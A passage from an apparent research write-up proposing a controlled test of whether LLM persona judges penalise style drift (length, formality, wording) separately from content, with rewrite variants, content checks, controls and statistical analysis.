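None of the human ratings in these studies isolates the effect of a persona's style. Konnelly and colleagues' annotators compared separate conversations, in which the customers also said different things. The raters in *DynSess* compared different models. Soumik's two readers saw the same content with and without markdown, but they chose the better answer and had no persona to compare it with. The gap between their preference for markdown and the Gemini judges' suggests that people and models can weigh layout very differently. It doesn't show whether readers who know Ines's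 description would give her formal and casual answers the same score.

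## A direct test for persona judges

Searches of preprints from June 2025 onward found no study that changes only the style or length of a persona's replies to be closer to the partner's, keeps their content fixed, and has a persona judge score both versions. An older or unpublished test may exist. The test below is therefore a proposal that combines methods published for other purposes.

*Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) comes close to a direct test. A model rewrites neutral sentences in a character's voice, and a judge gives each rewrite separate 1-to-5 ratings for keeping the meaning and for persona consistency. But the rewrites move toward the character's style, not a partner's, and persona consistency here means a match with the character's speaking style. This score is supposed to change with style, so the ratings can't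 reveal an unwanted effect of style.

### Versions of one reply

The test starts from replies that a persona has already written, such as Ines's formal answer about opening the hive in January. Suppose her partner writes short, casual messages and calls the hive "the box" and the bees "the girls". A language model then produces these versions:

| Version | Example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
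| Original | "I would advise against opening the hive in January." (49 words in full) | Starting point |
| Length only | Still formal, but 32 words | Effect of brevity |
| Formality only | "nah, i wouldn't go opening the hive in jan", about 49 words in full | Effect of register |
| Wording only | "I would advise against opening the box in January. The girls cluster together", 49 words in full | Effect of borrowing the partner's words |
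| All three | Short, casual, with "the box" and "the girls" | Total effect of moving toward the partner |
| Away from the partner | More formal than the original, about 75 words | Whether direction matters |
| Round trip | A rewrite turned back into the original style | Effect of rewriting itself |
| Violation | "I have lost more colonies to frost than to my own curiosity" | Whether the judge notices changed content |

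Each of the five style rewrites needs its own round trip, because shortening a reply and lengthening it again alters the text differently from swapping a few words and swapping them back. The effect of a style change is the rewrite's score minus the score of the round-trip reply, as in RATE.

The separate effects of style and length may not add up to their combined effect. A judge might score a short formal answer and a long casual one well, but give a lower score to an answer that is both short and casual because it looks careless.

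The shift away from the partner helps explain a penalty. If the judge favors formal prose in general, the more formal version should score higher than its round trip. If it favors a middling style for Ines, shifts in both directions should lower the score. Length should change by the same ratio in each direction. Going from 49 words to 32 cuts the reply to about 65% of its length, so the opposite shift takes it to 75 words. Formality is harder to balance because a very formal reply can't be made much more formal, so the originals should be moderately formal.

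Even the version that changes only length is hard to write. A formal 32-word answer might read, "I would advise against opening the hive in January. Every inspection costs the cluster heat, which it replaces from its stores. In thirty years, my curiosity has cost more colonies than frost." This answer no longer states that the bees cluster to keep warm.

### Checking that the content survived

The obvious check is to measure how similar the two texts are, but this can give the wrong answer. One common measure is the share of distinct words that the texts don't have in common:

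$$J = 1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the sets of words in the two texts. Ines's original answer has 43 distinct words and her casual one from turn 40 has 29. They share 12, so $J$ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80, even though the advice is the same. The violation in the table reverses her confession just by swapping "frost" and "my own curiosity", so its $J$ is 0, the same as for an exact copy.

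Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025) tested this weakness on a larger scale in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*. For each source sentence, they made one version that changed the style a lot but kept the content, and another that changed the style less but contained a deliberate error. Three people rated how well each of the 500 versions kept the content. The table shows how strongly automatic measures correlated with such human ratings, first on existing collections of rewrites by style-transfer systems and then on the new test set.

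| Measure | Existing rewrites | New test set |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning, word by word) | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| QuestEval (questions answered from both texts) | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 70B, told which style change to expect | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Similarity measures do well on ordinary rewrites, probably because the good ones tend to stay close to the source. They fail when a faithful rewrite looks very different from the source, and a persona test needs rewrites of that kind. Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content check has to account for the intended style change. They designed their test set to separate the two kinds of measure, and GPT-4o-mini generated 400 of the 500 examples, so the gap between the measures may be smaller on real replies.

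A prompted model can also be too lenient. In *PersonaFactory*, Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) rewrote users' messages to chatbots in the voices of synthetic personas. They first asked a model whether each rewrite still made the same request, and 96.6% passed. A stricter check then found that 74.0% of the rewrites made the same request, 18.5% added content, 4.1% dropped content, and 3.5% changed the scope. The first check had passed 91.5% of the rewrites that the stricter one flagged.

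Content added during rewriting is a particular danger in a persona test. One seed message in *PersonaFactory* was a request for a description of a world in which people fight a psychic force. The version rewritten for a sustainable fashion designer added requests for "thrifted futurism" and "quiet luxury". A persona judge would probably reward such references to the speaker's background, and researchers could mistake the higher score for an effect of style. They should therefore give the rewriter the target style but not Ines's description. The risk also depends on which model does the rewriting. With no persona in the prompt, Gemma-4-31B added content to none of the test messages, while Ministral-3-14B added content to 8.9% of them.

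For a persona, the strict check would have to cover stance as well as facts. Each reader could get only one version and a list of claims, such as "the bees lose heat when the hive is opened". They would mark whether Ines asserts, denies or omits each claim, and how firmly. This would show whether "nah" turns cautious advice into a flat refusal. Rule-based checks can help with names and numbers, but they also make mistakes. The number check in *PersonaFactory* searches for digits, so it would miss a change from "thirty" to "twenty" and report a loss if "30" became "thirty" on the way back.

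People also disagree about whether a rewrite keeps the meaning, so at least two readers should check each sampled rewrite. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between raters was 0.61 in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* and 0.77 in the 2025 meta-evaluation.

If one version of a reply fails, researchers should drop all versions of that reply, so that every comparison covers the same replies. Heavy rewrites will probably fail more often than light ones, so the style shift in the remaining set may be smaller than planned. Researchers should measure the shift after dropping the failed replies.

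### Measuring the size of the shift

Word overlap shows how much the wording changed, though it is a poor check on content. In *PersonaFactory*, same-language rewrites had an average $J$ of 0.443 and kept 73.7% of the longer words in the original message. Ines's casual answer keeps 10 of 37 such words, or 27%. This is a much heavier rewrite than is typical in that collection, so a test with typical rewrites could underestimate the effect on her score.

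Researchers also need to check each feature separately, because a rewriter may follow only some of its instructions. Doan and colleagues used fixed rules to compare each rewrite with the persona's prescribed habits. The rewrites matched on emoji 92.2% of the time, on punctuation 69.9% and on capitalisation 54.4%. The emoji figure may overstate how well the rewriter followed instructions, since a persona that never uses emoji matches whenever the rewriter adds none.

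Length responded least to rewriting. For personas that write long messages, the median rewrite was 1.56 times as long as the original. For personas that write short ones, it was exactly as long as the original. This may be partly because the pipeline rejected any rewrite below half the original length and instructed the model to keep every detail. If researchers used such a rewriter without counting words, their "length only" version would barely differ from the original, and they would wrongly conclude that length doesn't affect the judge's scores.

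The rewrites should match the style change in the conversations where the score fell, because published studies don't give a usable figure for how much a persona's formality shifts. Researchers can count words, contractions, slang and missing capitals in early and late replies, then aim for the same difference in the rewrites. If the persona drifted toward the model's default style instead of the partner's, the rewrites should move toward that default too, because making them casual would test a change that didn't occur.

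### Negative and positive controls

A drop of 0.2 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the judge's scores vary anyway and how much a real loss of character would lower them. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem in *DRIFTLENS*, which studied whether irrelevant facts about a user, such as age or occupation, change a model's reasoning. They placed three kinds of text before a question. Filler words, spaces and punctuation were the negative control, which should have little or no effect. Major life events, such as a bereavement, were the positive control, which should have a large effect. The user facts were the condition under study.

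For Claude Sonnet 4.6, one measure of change rose 77.8% above its usual run-to-run level after life events and 11.3% after filler, though the increase after filler was not statistically significant. The increase after user facts fell in between. Because the measure responded to life events and hardly to filler, the result for user facts was worth interpreting.

In a persona test, the simplest negative control is to score the same reply again. Adding a space at the end would also work, but adding punctuation would not, because punctuation is part of the style under study. The violation is the positive control. Fang and colleagues also express each effect relative to the noise, which for a persona judge would be

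$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{style}}-\mu_{\text{repeat}}}{\sigma_{\text{repeat}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{style}}$ is the average effect of the style change, $\mu_{\text{repeat}}$ is the average difference between two scorings of the same text, and $\sigma_{\text{repeat}}$ is the standard deviation of those differences. With an effect of −0.2, an average repeat difference of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, $d$ is −0.4. A very steady judge will have a large $d$ even if style costs few points, so the effect in points belongs beside it.

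The test needs more than one positive control, because judges in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* recognised opposite profiles far more easily than subtler mismatches. Besides the swap of "frost" and "curiosity", it should include a blatant violation, such as Ines recommending weekly inspections all winter. If the judge catches only the blatant violation, equal scores for Ines's two faithful answers prove little.

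### Changing the description and the context

Each persona description would have two forms that differ by one line. The neutral form covers Ines's age, trade and opinions, and the courteous form adds "writes in full, courteous sentences". A judge that works as intended should lower the casual version's score only under the courteous form. If it deducts the same amount under both, the deduction reflects the judge's own assumptions about how a beekeeper writes.

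A neutral description can still imply a style, so people need to check it before scoring begins. Fang and colleagues had three annotators check whether the user facts were irrelevant to each question, and removed 13% of their data as a result. Three readers could similarly decide whether Ines's description favours the formal or the casual version. Readers who know the description could also score a sample of both versions, which would show whether people apply the same penalty as the judge.

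Famous characters are a poor choice for the neutral condition. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) prints a judge's reasoning about a simulated conversation with Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*. One criticism is "Language more elaborate than her usual terse style." The information about her usual style may come from her profile or from the judge's training, so removing the line about style from her description might change nothing. Invented personas avoid this problem. Researchers who need known figures can remove the names, as Zhang and colleagues did in three of their five ways of describing the figures, but a detailed biography may still be enough to identify someone.

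The judge would also score every version twice, once with the partner's turns and once without them. If the casual version loses 0.4 points without the partner's turns but only 0.1 with them, the judge is partly adjusting for how the partner talks. The partner's words matter most for the wording-only version, because "the girls" is an odd name for bees unless the partner has just used it. Ines's own earlier turns should stay hidden in both conditions, so that the judge compares her reply with her description, not with her opening.

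The test also requires a choice of rubric. The knowledge and style rubrics that Luz de Araujo and colleagues used are a good pair. The style rubric gives a 3 for "notable inconsistencies in tone, content, or style", so a casual reply may correctly receive a lower style score, but a lower knowledge score for a faithful version would be an error.

### Scoring and analysis

Whole-number scores can hide small effects. On the harder test in *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, a Llama 3.1 judge scored the right reply above all its rivals in only 3.9% of cases, but the right reply won 58.3% of pairwise comparisons, counting each tie as half a win. Both figures can be true only if the judge gave many replies the same score.

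The paper's own method, PRISM, reads the probability that the model assigns to each label. The same idea works on a five-point scale:

$$\bar s=\sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k)$$

If a judge assigns a 70% probability to a score of 4 and 30% to a 5, the expected score is 4.3. If the probabilities are 90% and 10%, the expected score is 4.1, although 4 is the most likely score in both cases. Researchers can't get these probabilities from many commercial models, but they can approximate the expected score by asking repeatedly and averaging. Zhang and colleagues did this with three calls per answer. If a single score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6, the noise in the difference between two versions is about 0.85 with one call each and 0.49 with three. Averaging reduces only random noise, so it won't correct a judge's consistent bias against slang.

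For each reply, researchers subtract the round trip's average score from the rewrite's. They then average these differences within each persona and across personas:

$$\hat\Delta=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\frac{1}{n_p}\sum_{i=1}^{n_p}\big(\bar s_{pi}^{\text{rewrite}}-\bar s_{pi}^{\text{round trip}}\big)$$

$P$ is the number of personas, and $n_p$ is the number of replies from persona $p$. Comparing versions of the same reply cancels out differences in difficulty between questions.

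The margin of error has to reflect the number of personas as well as the number of replies. If slang costs Ines points in one reply, it probably does so in the others. With $n$ replies in total, $m$ per persona, and a correlation of $\rho$ between the differences from one persona, the data are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent replies. Forty personas with 25 replies each give 1,000 pairs, but if $\rho$ is 0.2, they are worth only about 172. With a standard deviation of 1 point across the paired differences, the standard error is 0.076 instead of 0.032. A cluster bootstrap handles this without the formula. It draws personas at random with replacement, keeps all the replies of each persona together, recalculates the effect, and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results give the margin of error.

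The complete test is large but feasible. Each reply has 12 versions: the original, five rewrites, five round trips and a violation. With two descriptions, two views of the conversation and three scorings, each reply needs 144 scores per rubric, or 144,000 for 1,000 replies. A pilot could use only the original, the combined rewrite, its round trip and the violation. But if brevity raises the score and slang lowers it, the two effects could cancel out in the combined rewrite, and the pilot would miss both.

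### A worked example

In an invented example, a persona's average score falls from 4.2 early in its conversations to 3.6 late in them. Researchers rewrite the early replies in the style of the late ones and have the judge score the rewrites under the neutral description.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 |
| Rewritten toward the partner | 3.9 |
| Round trip | 4.1 |
| Violation | 2.9 |

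The rewrite scores 0.3 points below the original, but some of that drop comes from rewriting alone, because the round trip is in the original style and still scores 0.1 lower. Comparing the rewrite with the round trip gives a corrected style effect of 3.9 − 4.1 = −0.2. If the effects of style and content add and the rewrites match the natural shift, style accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6-point drop, or one third. The judge also responds to content, since the violation lowers the score by 1.3 points.

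With the standard error of 0.076, the margin runs from about −0.35 to −0.05. Style could then account for anywhere from 8% to 58% of the drop, before allowing for uncertainty in the 0.6. A test may therefore establish that style matters without showing precisely how much of the drift it explains.

The estimate of one third is wrong if the rewrites shift the style too much or too little. If they moved twice as far toward casual as the real replies did, and each unit of shift lowers the score equally, the effect of the real shift is only 0.1, or one sixth of the drop. A round trip that doesn't return all the way leads to an underestimate. If it covers only 80% of the distance, the measured 0.2 becomes 0.25 for the full shift. Word and feature counts can reveal both problems.

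The effects of style and content may also not simply add. A judge might tolerate slang while Ines gives sound advice, but treat it as further evidence against her once the advice gets worse. To test this, researchers can rewrite the late replies in the early style and compare their scores with those of the late replies' own round trips. A gain of 0.2 would support simple addition. A gain of 0.5 would mean that style lowers the score more when the content is already weaker, and that it explains five sixths of the drop for these late replies.

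Round trips also can't remove a change of meaning that the first rewrite introduces and the second reverses. If the casual rewrite turns "I would advise against" into "nah" and the formal one turns it back, only the casual text is firmer. The corrected effect then includes any points that the judge deducts for firmness. The stance check therefore matters most for claims like this.
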